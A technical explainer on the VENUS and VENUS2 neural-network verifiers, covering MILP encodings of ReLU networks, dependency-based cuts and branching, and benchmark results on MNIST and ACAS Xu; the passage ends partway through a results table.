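# VENUS: Imperial College London's complete verifier for ReLU neural networks

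## What VENUS checks, and how the question becomes an integer program

VENUS (VErification of NeUral Systems) is a program that takes a trained neural network, a range of inputs and a condition on the outputs, and determines whether every input in the range produces an output that meets the condition. Elena Botoeva, Panagiotis Kouvaros, Jan Kronqvist, Alessio Lomuscio and Ruth Misener built it at Imperial College London and published it in *Efficient Verification of ReLU-Based Neural Networks via Dependency Analysis* (2020). Kouvaros and Lomuscio presented its successor, VENUS2, in *Towards Scalable Complete Verification of Relu Neural Networks via Dependency-based Branching* (2021). Like NSVerify, an earlier verifier from Lomuscio's group described in Akintunde, Lomuscio and colleagues' *Reachability Analysis for Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (2018), VENUS turns the network into an integer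 program. DARPA, the US defence research agency, funded part of the work through its Assured Autonomy programme, and the group's project page, SAIL's *Assured Autonomy (2018 - 2022)*, lists VENUS as the software that came out of the grant.

VENUS handles feed-forward networks, in which numbers pass through a series of layers in one direction. Each node in a layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and adds a constant to get its pre-activation, z. The node then applies a function called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs x = max(0, z). A ReLU node is active when it passes z through unchanged and inactive when it outputs 0.

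Training sets a neural network's weights, so nobody writes down the rule the network follows. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use one in an aircraft or a car. An image change too small for a person to notice can flip a classifier's answer. Testing finds some of these failures but cannot rule out others, because even a narrow range of inputs contains far more points than anyone can try. Verification tries to determine whether any input in the range causes a failure.

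### The verification problem

Let f be the function that the network computes, X a set of inputs and Y a set of acceptable outputs. The verification problem is to decide whether f(x) lies in Y for every x in X. Most uses of VENUS fall into two cases.

Local robustness is defined around one input, such as a photograph that the network classifies correctly. X contains every image whose pixels each differ from the original by no more than a chosen radius, and Y contains every output in which the original class still has the highest score. VENUS2 breaks this into one query per rival class, so a classifier of handwritten digits needs nine. For an image of a 7, each query checks whether the score for "7" is always higher than the score for one of the other digits. The network is robust at that image only if all nine answers are yes.

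Reachability is the question of whether some input in X can produce a particular output, usually an unwanted one. The verification problem is whether every input in X produces an output in Y. Botoeva and colleagues convert the first into the second by letting Y be everything except the particular output, then flipping the answer. In NSVerify's first experiments, Akintunde and colleagues tested a controller network meant to keep a pendulum upright. They asked whether a pendulum already falling to the left could be falling faster one step later. NSVerify found a state where it could, because the controller pushed the wrong way. It proved that no such state existed for the mirror-image case on the right, so the two queries together showed that the controller was lopsided.

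A verifier is sound if it never reports an unsafe network as safe. It is complete if, given enough time, it always reaches a definite answer. Kouvaros and Lomuscio prove that VENUS2's procedure is both, meaning that it returns yes exactly when every input in X gives an output in Y.

Incomplete methods give up the second guarantee for speed. They replace the true set of outputs with a larger set that is easier to compute. If the larger set fits inside Y, so does the true one, and the property holds. If it doesn't fit, the result is inconclusive, because the part outside Y may contain no real outputs and the network may still be robust.

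Akintunde and colleagues proved that the fixed-step reachability problems NSVerify solves are NP-complete, so every known method needs exponential time in the worst case. A complete verifier can therefore reach its time limit, which Botoeva and colleagues set to one hour in their experiments, without finding an answer.

### Bounds on a small network

Botoeva and colleagues illustrate their method on a network with two inputs and two layers of two nodes. The inputs are a, between 0 and 1, and b, between −1 and 1. The first layer computes x1 = max(0, a + b) and x2 = max(0, b − a). The second layer applies ReLU to x1 − x2 and to x1 + x2.

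Before building its integer program, VENUS needs a lower bound l and an upper bound u on each pre-activation. It computes them with interval arithmetic, which combines the extreme values of a node's inputs. Here, a + b ranges from 0 + (−1) = −1 to 1 + 1 = 2, and b − a ranges from −1 − 1 = −2 to 1 − 0 = 1. The ReLU replaces negative values with 0, so x1 lies between 0 and 2 and x2 between 0 and 1. In the second layer, the same method gives a range of 0 − 1 = −1 to 2 − 0 = 2 for x1 − x2 and 0 to 3 for x1 + x2.

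| Pre-activation | l | u | State over the whole input range |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | −1 | 2 | unstable |
| b − a | −2 | 1 | unstable |
| x1 − x2 | −1 | 2 | unstable |
| x1 + x2 | 0 | 3 | stable, always active |

A node is stable when its bounds fix its state. The x1 + x2 node never receives a negative number, so the plain equation output = input describes its ReLU. The other three nodes are unstable because their bounds lie on both sides of zero, so each could be active or inactive. A configuration labels each unstable node active or inactive, which gives 2³ = 8 configurations for three unstable nodes. Within one configuration the whole network is linear and easy to analyse, but the number of configurations doubles with each additional unstable node.

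Interval bounds are always safe but often loose, because interval arithmetic treats x1 and x2 as if they could vary independently. For x1 + x2 to reach 3, x1 would have to be 2, which needs a = 1, while x2 would have to be 1, which needs a = 0. The true maximum is 2. The effect is worse for the x1 − x2 node, which interval arithmetic marks as unstable even though it is always active. Since a is never negative, a + b is never smaller than b − a, so x1 is never smaller than x2.

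### One 0/1 variable per unstable node

A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) is a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. The ReLU is not linear, because its graph has a bend at zero. The big-M encoding gets round this by giving each unstable node a variable δ that is 1 when the node is active and 0 when it is inactive, and then imposing four inequalities:

- x ≥ 0
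- x ≥ z
- x ≤ uδ
- x ≤ z − l(1 − δ)

For the b − a node, where l = −2 and u = 1, these become:

- x2 ≥ 0
- x2 ≥ b − a
- x2 ≤ δ
- x2 ≤ b − a + 2(1 − δ)

The two values of δ reproduce the two halves of the ReLU exactly. When δ = 0, the first line gives x2 ≥ 0 and the third gives x2 ≤ 0, so x2 = 0. The second then requires b − a ≤ 0, which is the condition for the node to be inactive, and the fourth adds nothing because b − a never falls below −2. When δ = 1, the second and fourth lines together give x2 = b − a, and the first then requires b − a ≥ 0. The third adds nothing because b − a never exceeds 1.

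VENUS combines these inequalities for every unstable node with an equation for every stable one, the limits on the inputs, and the requirement that the output lie outside Y. Any solution to the resulting program gives a counterexample, an input in X that breaks the property, so the property holds exactly when the program has no solution. This correspondence comes from *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks* (Lomuscio and Maganti, 2017), which proved that an output set is reachable exactly when the matching program has a solution. VENUS2 instead minimises a linear function of the outputs, such as one class's score minus another's, and the property holds if the minimum is above zero.

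NSVerify's encoding used a single large constant M in place of each node's own l and u, and gave δ the opposite meaning, with 1 for inactive. The two encodings are equivalent when δ must be 0 or 1, but they differ when δ can take values in between, which solvers allow at the start.

### Relaxation and search

Allowing each δ to be any number from 0 to 1 gives the linear relaxation, which a computer can solve quickly but which includes points the network cannot produce. At a = b = 0, the b − a node receives 0 and outputs 0. But with δ = 2/3, the third and fourth inequalities both allow x2 up to 2/3 (for the fourth, 0 + 2 × 1/3 = 2/3), so the relaxation accepts any x2 between 0 and 2/3.

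Eliminating δ from the last two inequalities gives the ceiling in general form:

x ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

This line runs from (z, x) = (l, 0) to (u, u). Together with x ≥ 0 and x ≥ z, it encloses a triangle whose two lower sides are the true ReLU. The gap between the line and the ReLU is widest at z = 0, where it equals −lu/(u − l), so tighter bounds mean a smaller triangle. A single constant M is much looser, since with M = 10, NSVerify's inequalities allow x2 up to 5 at the same point.

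Branch-and-bound is the standard way to get from the relaxation to a definite answer. Suppose the property is that x1 + x2 never exceeds 2.5. It is true, since the real maximum is 2, but the interval bound of 3 does not prove it. The solver looks for a violation:

1. It solves the relaxation with x1 + x2 ≥ 2.5 added. There is a solution at a = b = 1, with x1 = 2 and x2 = 2/3, for a total of 8/3. The solution is false, because the network's real x2 there is 0, and the giveaway is that δ for the b − a node equals 2/3.
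2. It splits on that variable. With δ = 0, x2 is 0 and the sum cannot exceed 2, so this branch has no solution.
3. With δ = 1, x2 equals b − a, and the largest sum the relaxation allows is 7/3, at a = 0 and b = 1. That is also below 2.5, so this branch closes too.

The program is infeasible, so the property holds. The search solved three linear programs without fixing the state of the other two unstable nodes. If it had split first on the a + b node, it would have needed five, because the branch with that node active still contains the false solution at a = b = 1. VENUS2 is largely an attempt to choose the order of splitting well.

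According to Botoeva and colleagues, the computation this search needs depends on the number of unstable nodes, which determines how many splits there could be, and on the tightness of the bounds, which determines how early a branch closes. The network they trained on handwritten digits has 1,024 hidden nodes, so a search that closed few branches early would be impractical. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2019) showed that several verifiers with different origins are special cases of branch-and-bound that differ in how they compute bounds and where they split.

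VENUS leaves the search to Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, and adds extra constraints, called cuts, while Gurobi runs. α,β-CROWN, which won the field's 2026 competition, still uses the same general approach, a mixed-integer formulation, for smaller networks, although it works mainly by fast bound calculations on graphics processors, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

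The soundness proof treats the network as a function on real numbers, but the Gurobi solver and the deployed network both round their arithmetic. Lomuscio and Maganti warned in 2017 that rounding could make an unsafe system look safe, and they added small slack terms between layers to absorb the error, with a total allowance of about one millionth in most of their experiments. Akintunde and colleagues repeated the warning for NSVerify but found no wrong answers in practice. The problem is still open. Ladner and colleagues note that many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, and that an input very close to the boundary of a property may or may not be a counterexample depending on how the network is run. Rounding probably matters little for properties that hold with some margin.

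### Tighter bounds from symbolic intervals

Loose bounds leave more nodes unstable and enlarge the triangles, so VENUS uses symbolic intervals as well as interval arithmetic. The idea comes from *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018). The paper's smallest example is a network that computes 2x − x for x between 0 and 1. Interval arithmetic bounds 2x between 0 and 2 and x between 0 and 1, which puts the difference between −1 and 2. Symbolic intervals keep both terms as formulas in x, so the difference simplifies to x, which lies between 0 and 1.

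The same paper has a toy steering network with two inputs, the distance d to another aircraft (4 to 6) and its angle of approach t (1 to 5). Two nodes compute 2d + 3t and d + t, and the output is their difference. Plain interval arithmetic gives the output a range of 0 to 22, which is too wide to prove that it stays below 20. Simplifying the difference to d + 2t gives a range of 6 to 16, which proves it.

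Both nodes in the steering example are stable, so the formulas can pass through them. An unstable node's output is not a single linear formula, so the 2018 tool, ReluVal, used plain numbers there. Neurify, a second tool from the same group, instead keeps one formula as a lower bound and another as an upper bound. As Wang, Pei and colleagues explain in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018), these bounds are parallel lines of slope u/(u − l). The upper line is the sloping side of the triangle above. Botoeva and colleagues cite Neurify's version.

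On the example network it gives x1 ≤ (2/3)(a + b + 1) and x2 ≤ (1/3)(b − a + 2). Adding the two yields

x1 + x2 ≤ a/3 + b + 4/3

which is at most 8/3, reached at a = b = 1. The upper bound has come down from 3, though it is still above the true maximum of 2. The lower bound actually gets worse, falling from 0 to −1, so a careful verifier keeps the better of the two methods' results on each side. For x1 − x2 the formulas give −1 and 2, the same as before. That node is always active, yet it still looks unstable and still costs the program a δ. Working out what one node's state implies for another is VENUS's way of getting at savings that bounds alone miss.

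## Dependencies between ReLU nodes, and the cuts VENUS adds

Two unstable nodes have a dependency if, for every input in the range, a particular state of one node forces the other into a particular state. In the example network, the x1 − x2 node depends on the b − a node. When the b − a node is inactive, x2 is 0, so x1 − x2 equals x1. Since x1 is never negative, the x1 − x2 node must be active.

There are four types of dependency, because each of the two nodes has two states. Each type rules out one of the four combinations of states that a pair of nodes could take, and a single linear constraint on the nodes' 0/1 variables expresses it:

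| First node | Forces second node to be | Combination ruled out | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| active | inactive | both active | δ1 + δ2 ≤ 1 |
| inactive | active | both inactive | δ1 + δ2 ≥ 1 |
| active | active | first active, second inactive | δ1 ≤ δ2 |
| inactive | inactive | first inactive, second active | δ2 ≤ δ1 |

A dependency rules out one combination of two nodes' states, which appears in 2^(n−2) of the 2^n configurations of n unstable nodes. This removes a quarter of the configurations, or two of the eight in the example. Ten dependencies on separate pairs of nodes leave (3/4)^10, or about 5.6%. Ten that share a node can remove less. If one node being inactive fixes the states of ten others, just over half the configurations remain, because the dependencies rule out nothing when that node is active. The time saved is also a smaller fraction than the configurations removed,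 because branch-and-bound would have eliminated many of them early without the dependencies.

### Finding dependencies between layers

Botoeva and colleagues test a pair of nodes in consecutive layers with one subtraction. An inactive node outputs 0, so it contributes nothing to the next layer. The test takes its largest possible contribution out of the later node's bound and checks whether the bound reaches zero. Let l and u be the later node's bounds, w the weight on the connection, and u′ the earlier node's largest output. If the earlier node is inactive, the later one is:

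- inactive when u − wu′ ≤ 0
- active when l − wu′ ≥ 0

For the b − a and x1 − x2 nodes, l = −1, w = −1 and u′ = 1, so the second test gives −1 + 1 = 0 and the x1 − x2 node must be active. The paper's figure caption gives this state as "inactive", but that is a slip, since the result is also "strictly active" in the text's worked example. The test finds no dependency when the earlier node is active, because that node's output could be anything from 0 to u′.

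The x1 − x2 node is always active, but interval arithmetic did not show this. The dependency partly makes up for this by showing that the node is active whenever the b − a node is inactive.

The subtraction is safe only if the bound includes the earlier node's contribution in full, as an interval-arithmetic bound does. Suppose the later node received x1 − x2 − 0.5. Its true minimum is −0.5, which the test would turn into +0.5, wrongly implying that the node must be active. At a = 0 and b = −1, both x1 and x2 are 0, and the node receives −0.5. With the interval bound of −1.5, the test correctly finds no dependency. Botoeva and colleagues do not state this condition, and VENUS also computes tighter symbolic bounds, so an implementer has to be careful about which bound to use here.

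### Finding dependencies within a layer

Two nodes in the same layer do not feed each other, but they share inputs. The test for such a pair works out the range of each pre-activation when the other is exactly zero. Take the a + b and b − a nodes, with a now limited to between 0.1 and 1:

- When b − a = 0, b equals a, so a + b = 2a, which lies between 0.2 and 2.
- When a + b = 0, b equals −a, so b − a = −2a, which lies between −2 and −0.2.

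The first range is entirely positive and the second entirely negative, so if the a + b node is inactive, the b − a node is too. Suppose instead that some input made a + b negative and b − a positive. Move in a straight line from that input to one where b − a = 0. There a + b is positive, so a + b must have crossed zero on the way, while b − a was still positive, which contradicts the second range.

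The other sign patterns give the other types of dependency. For example, if both ranges are negative, the two nodes cannot both be active. The test requires strict inequalities, so it finds no dependency when a has its original range of 0 to 1, because both ranges then touch zero.

### Nodes further apart

VENUS does not test for dependencies between nodes that are two or more layers apart. Botoeva and colleagues justify this with a lemma that any configuration satisfying all the consecutive-layer dependencies also satisfies every longer one. Intuitively, a node can affect a distant node only through the layers in between, so a long dependency should break down into a chain of short ones.

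This is true of chains, but an effect can also pass through a middle node without fixing that node's state. Let two unstable first-layer nodes have outputs p and q, each between 0 and 1. A second-layer node receives p + q − 0.5 and outputs r, and a third-layer node receives r − 1. If the first node is inactive, p is 0, so r is at most 0.5 and the third-layer node must be inactive. The second-layer node could still be in either state, so no chain of consecutive-layer dependencies connects the first node to the third-layer node, and the lemma fails as stated. VENUS therefore misses some dependencies and searches more than it needs to, but the missing cuts cannot make its answer wrong.

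*DEEPSPLIT*, a later Imperial verifier by Henriksen and Lomuscio, estimates partial effects of this kind. It calculates what fraction of a later node's relaxation error would disappear if the search split on an earlier node, whereas VENUS records only whether one node fixes another.

### The dependency cut

VENUS gives each dependency to the Gurobi solver as a cut. For the b − a and x1 − x2 nodes, the cut is

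δ(b − a) + δ(x1 − x2) ≥ 1

This cut rules out both nodes being inactive and tightens the relaxation. At a = 0 and b = −1, the true output of the x1 − x2 node is 0, but the big-M relaxation allows values up to 2/3. The cut lowers that maximum to 1/2. Once the search fixes the b − a node as inactive, the cut forces δ(x1 − x2) to be 1, which lowers the maximum to 0.

Few dependencies exist at the start of a search, because most bounds are wide and one node's state rarely determines another's. VENUS therefore looks for them while Gurobi is running. Gurobi pauses at points called callbacks, where outside code can add constraints. At a callback, VENUS uses the node states fixed so far to recompute the bounds of the remaining nodes, runs the dependency tests and adds the resulting cuts. For a network of k layers with at most s nodes each, the time this takes grows with k × s².

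A dependency found this way may hold only in the current branch, so the cut needs an escape clause. Let D be the sum of δ over every node that the branch fixes as inactive, plus the sum of 1 − δ over every node it fixes as active. D is 0 inside the branch and at least 1 for any configuration outside it. The general form of the cut is

γ2 ≤ γ1 + D

where γ1 is 0 if the first node is in the state that triggers the dependency and 1 if it is not, and γ2 is 0 if the second node is in the forced state and 1 if it is not. Inside the branch, the cut enforces the dependency. Outside it, the right-hand side is at least 1 and the left-hand side is never more than 1, so the cut has no effect. If VENUS had found the example's dependency in a branch where some other node k was active, the cut would read δ(b − a) + δ(x1 − x2) + (1 − δk) ≥ 1.

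The example network also shows a problem with ties. By the first subtraction test, an inactive a + b node forces the x1 − x2 node to be inactive, because 2 − 2 = 0. The matching cut is δ(x1 − x2) ≤ δ(a + b). If both first-layer nodes are inactive, this cut requires δ(x1 − x2) to be 0, while the other requires it to be 1. The program would then exclude every input with b below −a, which is a quarter of the input range, along with any counterexample there. The cuts conflict because x1 − x2 is exactly zero throughout that region, so the node counts as both active and inactive. Making one of the two tests strict would solve this. The problem probably did not affect the published experiments, because a trained network is unlikely to have a pre-activation of exactly zero across a whole region.

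### Ideal cuts

The 2020 version of VENUS also adds cuts that concern one node at a time. They come from *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* by Anderson, Huchette and colleagues (2018), who showed that the big-M relaxation is loose because it uses only a node's total pre-activation, regardless of which inputs produced it. For a node that adds up m inputs, each between −1 and 1, the relaxation allows an output of m/2 at some points where the true output is 0.

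Let the node's inputs be v1 to vm, with weights wi and constant c. For each input, let Li be the end of its range that makes wi·vi smallest, and Ui the end that makes it largest. Every subset S of the inputs gives one valid inequality:

x ≤ Σ(i in S) wi(vi − Li(1 − δ)) + (c + Σ(i not in S) wi·Ui)δ

For the b − a node there are four subsets, and the first two give inequalities that big-M already has:

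- neither input: x2 ≤ δ
- both inputs: x2 ≤ b − a + 2(1 − δ)
- b only: x2 ≤ b + 1 − δ
- a only: x2 ≤ 1 − a

At a = b = 0, big-M alone allows values of x2 up to 2/3. The inequality for b lowers this bound to 1/2, since x2 can now be at most δ and at most 1 − δ. No linear constraint on this node alone could lower the bound further, because the point lies halfway between (0, 1), where the node outputs 1, and (0, −1), where it outputs 0. Any linear constraint that allows both of those outputs must also allow their average, 1/2, at the midpoint.

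The inequality for a, x2 ≤ 1 − a, helps even more here. With big-M alone, proving that x1 + x2 never exceeds 2.5 took three linear programs because of a false solution at a = b = 1. The inequality forces x2 to be 0 at that point. Adding this one cut lowers the relaxation's maximum for x1 + x2 from 8/3 to at most 7/3, which proves the property without branching.

Anderson and colleagues call the full set of inequalities ideal because every corner of the resulting relaxation has δ equal to 0 or 1. They also proved that none of the inequalities is redundant. A node with m inputs has 2^m inequalities, so a node that takes all 784 pixels of a handwritten digit image as input has 2^784, far too many to write down.

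A solver only needs the cuts that its current solution violates, and finding the most violated one takes time proportional to m. Each input adds either wi(vi − Li(1 − δ)) or wi·Ui·δ to the right-hand side, depending on whether it is in S. Choosing the smaller term for each input separately gives the smallest right-hand side. At the false solution a = b = 1 with δ = 2/3, the terms for a are −2/3 and 0, so a goes into S. The terms for b are 4/3 and 2/3, so b stays out. The result is x2 ≤ 1 − a, the cut that removes the false solution.

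Ideal cuts make the description of a single node as tight as possible, but only dependency cuts express how two nodes' states constrain each other.

It is unclear whether VENUS2 kept the ideal cuts. *Towards Scalable Complete Verification of Relu Neural Networks via Dependency-based Branching* describes a tool based on VENUS and discusses dependency cuts, but doesn't mention adding ideal cuts. It cites Anderson's work among the encodings it builds on, but the encoding it presents is plain big-M, with simpler equations for nodes whose state is known.

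### What each kind of cut contributed

Botoeva and colleagues tested the techniques separately on 100 images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with a one-hour limit per image. The averages below cover only the 97 images that every variant solved.

| Variant | Images solved | Average on 97 images (s) | Total for all 100 (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big-M alone | 98 | 38.15 | 13,555 |
| Ideal cuts | 100 | 36.02 | 6,778 |
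| Dependencies between layers | 99 | 30.06 | 8,561 |
| Dependencies within layers | 98 | 33.03 | 10,427 |
| Both kinds of dependency | 98 | 25.81 | 9,729 |
| Everything | 100 | 26.52 | 5,953 |

Dependencies reduced the average time by about a third, and ideal cuts reduced it by about 6%. The ranking by total time is different, but the totals mostly reflect timeouts. Two unsolved images add 7,200 seconds, which is more than half the total for big-M alone and nearly three-quarters of the total for both kinds of dependency.

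Ideal cuts helped on the three remaining images. These took about 3,320 seconds with ideal cuts alone and 3,380 with everything switched on, so adding dependencies did not speed them up. Dependencies seem to speed up ordinary problems, while ideal cuts help solve a few hard ones, though three images are little evidence. The variant with both kinds of dependency solved one image fewer than the variant with only the between-layer kind, which suggests that results near the time limit are partly luck.

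Botoeva and colleagues conclude that combining ideal cuts and dependencies beats using either alone on every measure. In their results, however, dependencies alone had a slightly lower average time than all the techniques together. The full combination also includes input splitting, which halves the range of one input to get two smaller problems. Splitting on its own raised the average to 42.58 seconds. No variant combined ideal cuts and dependencies without splitting, so the experiment does not isolate their combined effect.

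The gain from ideal cuts in the VENUS test is much smaller than the one Anderson and colleagues reported. In their test of 100 problems from a small MNIST network, Gurobi averaged 1,233 seconds with its default settings and reached the 30-minute limit on 79 problems. Replacing Gurobi's own cuts with ideal cuts reduced the average to 174 seconds. Their network was convolutional, so each early node read a small patch of the image, whereas every first-layer node in the VENUS test reads the whole image. The VENUS average also excludes the hardest images by design.

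### The cost of adding cuts

Each cut makes later linear programs larger, and searching for dependencies takes time. Botoeva and colleagues therefore ran the dependency analysis at only a small share of Gurobi's callbacks, and measured the average time on 100 MNIST images at different rates. VENUS was fastest at rates between 0.00014 and 0.00025, or roughly one callback in 4,000 to 7,000. The best rate probably varies with the network, and they turned the analysis off for a set of small aircraft-control networks.

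### Cuts from the search itself

*Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2024) introduced BICCOS, a more recent method that derives cuts from branches the search has already closed. It is now part of α,β-CROWN. Suppose the search fixes two nodes as inactive and proves that this branch contains no counterexample. BICCOS then adds δ1 + δ2 ≥ 1. This has the same form as a VENUS cut, but a VENUS dependency means that no input makes both nodes inactive, whereas the BICCOS cut means only that any input that does so satisfies the property being checked. BICCOS cuts can involve any number of nodes, and they hold throughout the search, so they need no escape clause.

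Such a cut has little effect on its own, because every branch still open already differs from the closed one. Zhou and colleagues therefore shorten the cut by dropping the decisions that contributed least to closing the branch, typically half of those eligible, and check whether the rest still close it. If they do, the shorter cut rules out more configurations and can help in other branches. They also run several small searches with different splitting orders first, so that cuts from one can close branches in another.

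On one network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, the basic version of BICCOS raised the share of images verified from 45.5% to 47.5%. The average number of branches explored on the hard images fell from about 63,800 to 18,600. On another network, the share verified rose from 51% to 55%, but the average number of branches also rose, from about 1,600 to 26,600. These averages cover only the images each version verified, so verifying harder images can raise the average.

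Zhou and colleagues credit the 2020 VENUS paper with exploring similar cuts, but note that it did not derive them from closed branches and had no way to strengthen them. They also compared BICCOS directly with VENUS2, giving the BICCOS cuts to an ordinary integer-programming solver so that α,β-CROWN's GPU calculations would not provide an advantage. The solver was faster than VENUS2 on all four benchmarks, even though VENUS2 also splits each problem into easier ones beforehand. However, they had to run BICCOS first to generate the cuts, and they do not say whether the reported times include that step.

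## How VENUS and VENUS2 divide a problem into smaller ones

VENUS and VENUS2 both break a verification problem into easier ones for Gurobi to solve. VENUS does this by halving the range of one input, while VENUS2 picks a ReLU node and treats its active and inactive states as two separate problems.

### Halving an input's range

A narrower input range gives tighter bounds, which make more nodes stable. VENUS therefore tries halving each input's range in turn, computes the share of the network's nodes that are stable in each half, and keeps the split with the highest average share.

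In the example network, interval arithmetic finds one stable node out of four over the full range. The two possible splits give:

| Input halved | Stable nodes, lower half | Stable nodes, upper half | Average share |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0.25 |
| b | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0.625 |

VENUS would split the range of b in half at 0. In the lower half, where b is between −1 and 0, the b − a node is always inactive, so x2 is 0 and the x1 − x2 node is always active. This leaves one unstable node in the lower half and two in the upper half, for a total of 2 + 4 = 6 configurations instead of 8.

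Each round of splitting can double the number of problems, so VENUS needs a rule for when to stop. Botoeva and colleagues give a problem at depth d the score

score = (its stable share − the original problem's stable share) / d^(1/m)

The original problem has depth 1, and each split adds 1. A larger value of the setting m weakens the penalty for depth. VENUS splits a problem only if the average score of the two halves is higher than the current score.

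Suppose the original problem had a stable share of 0.30, the current one is at depth 4 with a share of 0.50, and its two halves would average 0.51. The gain over the original would rise from 0.20 to 0.21, while the depth would rise from 4 to 5:

| m | Current score | Average score of the halves | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.187 | 0.194 | split |
| 4 | 0.1414 | 0.1404 | stop |

The halves would need an average stable share of about 0.512 to justify the split with m = 4, but only about 0.502 with m = 20. The original problem always scores 0, so the first split goes ahead if it raises the average stable share at all.

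VENUS also stops splitting once the stable share reaches a cut-off, whatever the scores are. Botoeva and colleagues used m = 20 and a cut-off of 0.7 for ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. For image networks they used m = 4 and a cut-off of 0.4, so VENUS would have stopped before reaching the problem in the example.

The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs, and an MNIST image has 784. Halving every input once gives 32 problems for ACAS Xu and 2^784 for MNIST. A single split also narrows a node's range much less on an image. If a first-layer node weights all its inputs equally and they have equal ranges, halving one input narrows the node's range by 10% when there are five inputs, but by only 0.06% when there are 784. Choosing the split also takes more computation, because trying both halves of every input requires 1,568 bound calculations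 for an image and 10 for an ACAS Xu network.

The experiments fit this pattern. Botoeva and colleagues attribute VENUS's large lead over NSVerify on ACAS Xu, where they had turned off dependency analysis, to input splitting. On MNIST, splitting alone increased the average solving time.

VENUS splits and solves in parallel. Splitter processes divide the input range and put the resulting problems in a queue. Worker processes take problems from the queue, encode them as integer programs and solve them with Gurobi, using dependency analysis if it is enabled. A single counterexample disproves the property, so VENUS stops as soon as a worker finds one. It can report that the property holds only after every worker has finished. On a four-core machine, Botoeva and colleagues ran two splitters and four workers for ACAS Xu, and two of each for images.

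### Splitting on the node that fixes the most others

The 2020 version of VENUS let Gurobi choose which node to split on. The search used dependencies only as cuts, so it gave no special priority to a node whose state would fix many others. *Towards Scalable Complete Verification of Relu Neural Networks via Dependency-based Branching* moved the first few choices from Gurobi to VENUS2. VENUS2 also kept the cuts, according to Kouvaros and Lomuscio's entry in *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021).

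VENUS2 starts by building a dependency graph. Each unstable node has two points in the graph, one for its active state and one for its inactive state. An arrow runs from one state to another if the first forces the second, so the points reachable from a state are those it forces, directly or through a chain. A node's dependency degree is the number of points reachable from its active state plus the number reachable from its inactive state, counting the two starting points. VENUS2 splits on the node with the highest degree.

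For example, a network might have five unstable nodes, A to E. If A is active, B and C must be inactive. If A is inactive, D and E must be active. Each dependency also works in reverse. If B is active, A must be inactive, so D and E must be active.

| Node | Forced when it is active | Forced when it is inactive | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B and C inactive | D and E active | 3 + 3 = 6 |
| B or C | A inactive, D and E active | nothing | 4 + 1 = 5 |
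| D or E | nothing | A active, B and C inactive | 1 + 4 = 5 |

VENUS2 splits on A, which leaves only D and E needing 0/1 variables when A is active, and only B and C when A is inactive. Each of the two subproblems has four configurations, so the total falls from 32 to 8. Splitting on B would have left 18, because B being inactive fixes none of the others.

Dependency cuts would rule out the same 24 configurations, but Gurobi would start with one program containing five 0/1 variables and might not branch on A first. VENUS2 instead gives Gurobi two programs with two variables each, and the newly fixed nodes can tighten the bounds on later nodes.

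In the branch where A is inactive, the program sets A's output to 0 and requires its pre-activation to be at most 0. Without the second condition, Gurobi could return a false counterexample in which A should have been active. Kouvaros and Lomuscio omit this condition for nodes that a dependency forces to be inactive, because the dependency already guarantees it.

VENUS2 repeats the process on each smaller problem until it reaches a set depth, then gives the remaining integer programs to Gurobi, which can solve them in parallel. Splitting on every unstable node would leave only linear programs, which are easy to solve, but there would be far too many of them.

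### Contradictions and correctness

Sometimes one state of a node forces another node to be both active and inactive. No input can put the first node in that state, so VENUS2 discards the branch without solving it. If B being inactive also forced D to be active, and C being inactive forced D to be inactive, then A could never be active, and only the branch with A inactive would remain.

Kouvaros and Lomuscio prove soundness and completeness by induction on the depth. Every input makes the chosen node either active or inactive, so the two smaller problems together cover the whole input range. Fixing the forced nodes excludes no real inputs, and the final integer programs are exact. The depth setting therefore affects how long VENUS2 takes but not its answer.

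The proof relies on every dependency in the graph being true, so the exact ties that produce conflicting cuts could also cause errors in VENUS2. In the example network with a limited to between 0.1 and 1, an inactive a + b node forces the x1 − x2 node to be both active and inactive under the published tests. VENUS2 would discard that branch and miss any counterexample in it, although the branch contains real inputs such as a = 0.5, b = −1.

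### Reducing the overhead

For a network of L layers with at most S nodes each, Kouvaros and Lomuscio put the worst-case cost of branching to depth k at

O(2^k × L × S³ × (L + S))

Each extra level of depth doubles this computation. In a network with wide layers, doubling the width multiplies it by almost 16. VENUS2 can reduce it in two ways.

The first, iterative branching, uses one dependency graph for several splits. VENUS2 keeps splitting until no remaining node in the graph has any dependencies, then recomputes the bounds and builds a new graph. The old graph doesn't include dependencies that earlier splits created, so VENUS2 may not always choose the node with the highest degree.

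The second is the branch monitor, which prevents VENUS2 from building graphs for easy problems. VENUS2 first gives the whole problem to Gurobi. If Gurobi explores a set number of subproblems in its own search without finishing, VENUS2 goes back to the original problem and starts dependency-based branching.

Kouvaros and Lomuscio chose different settings for different networks:

| Network | Gurobi subproblems before branching starts | Branching depth |
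|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two layers | 10,000 | 4 |
| MNIST, four layers | 5,000 | 4 |
| MNIST, six layers | 500 | 7 |
| ACAS Xu | 500 | 7 |

Gurobi solves subproblems quickly on the small network, so it can explore many before VENUS2 needs to do its own branching. Kouvaros and Lomuscio found that intermediate values worked best for both settings. Branching too early wastes time on easy problems, while branching too deep means splitting on nodes that fix few others. They tested the settings on problems that also appear in their main results, so the chosen values may suit those problems better than new ones.

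### The 2021 tests

Kouvaros and Lomuscio tested changes to VENUS2 on three MNIST networks with 256 nodes per layer. Each network had 25 problems with a perturbation radius of 0.05 and a 30-minute limit. The percentages below are increases in average time over the standard version.

| Version | Two layers | Four layers | Six layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25 solved, 2.8 s | 25 solved, 383 s | 25 solved, 606 s |
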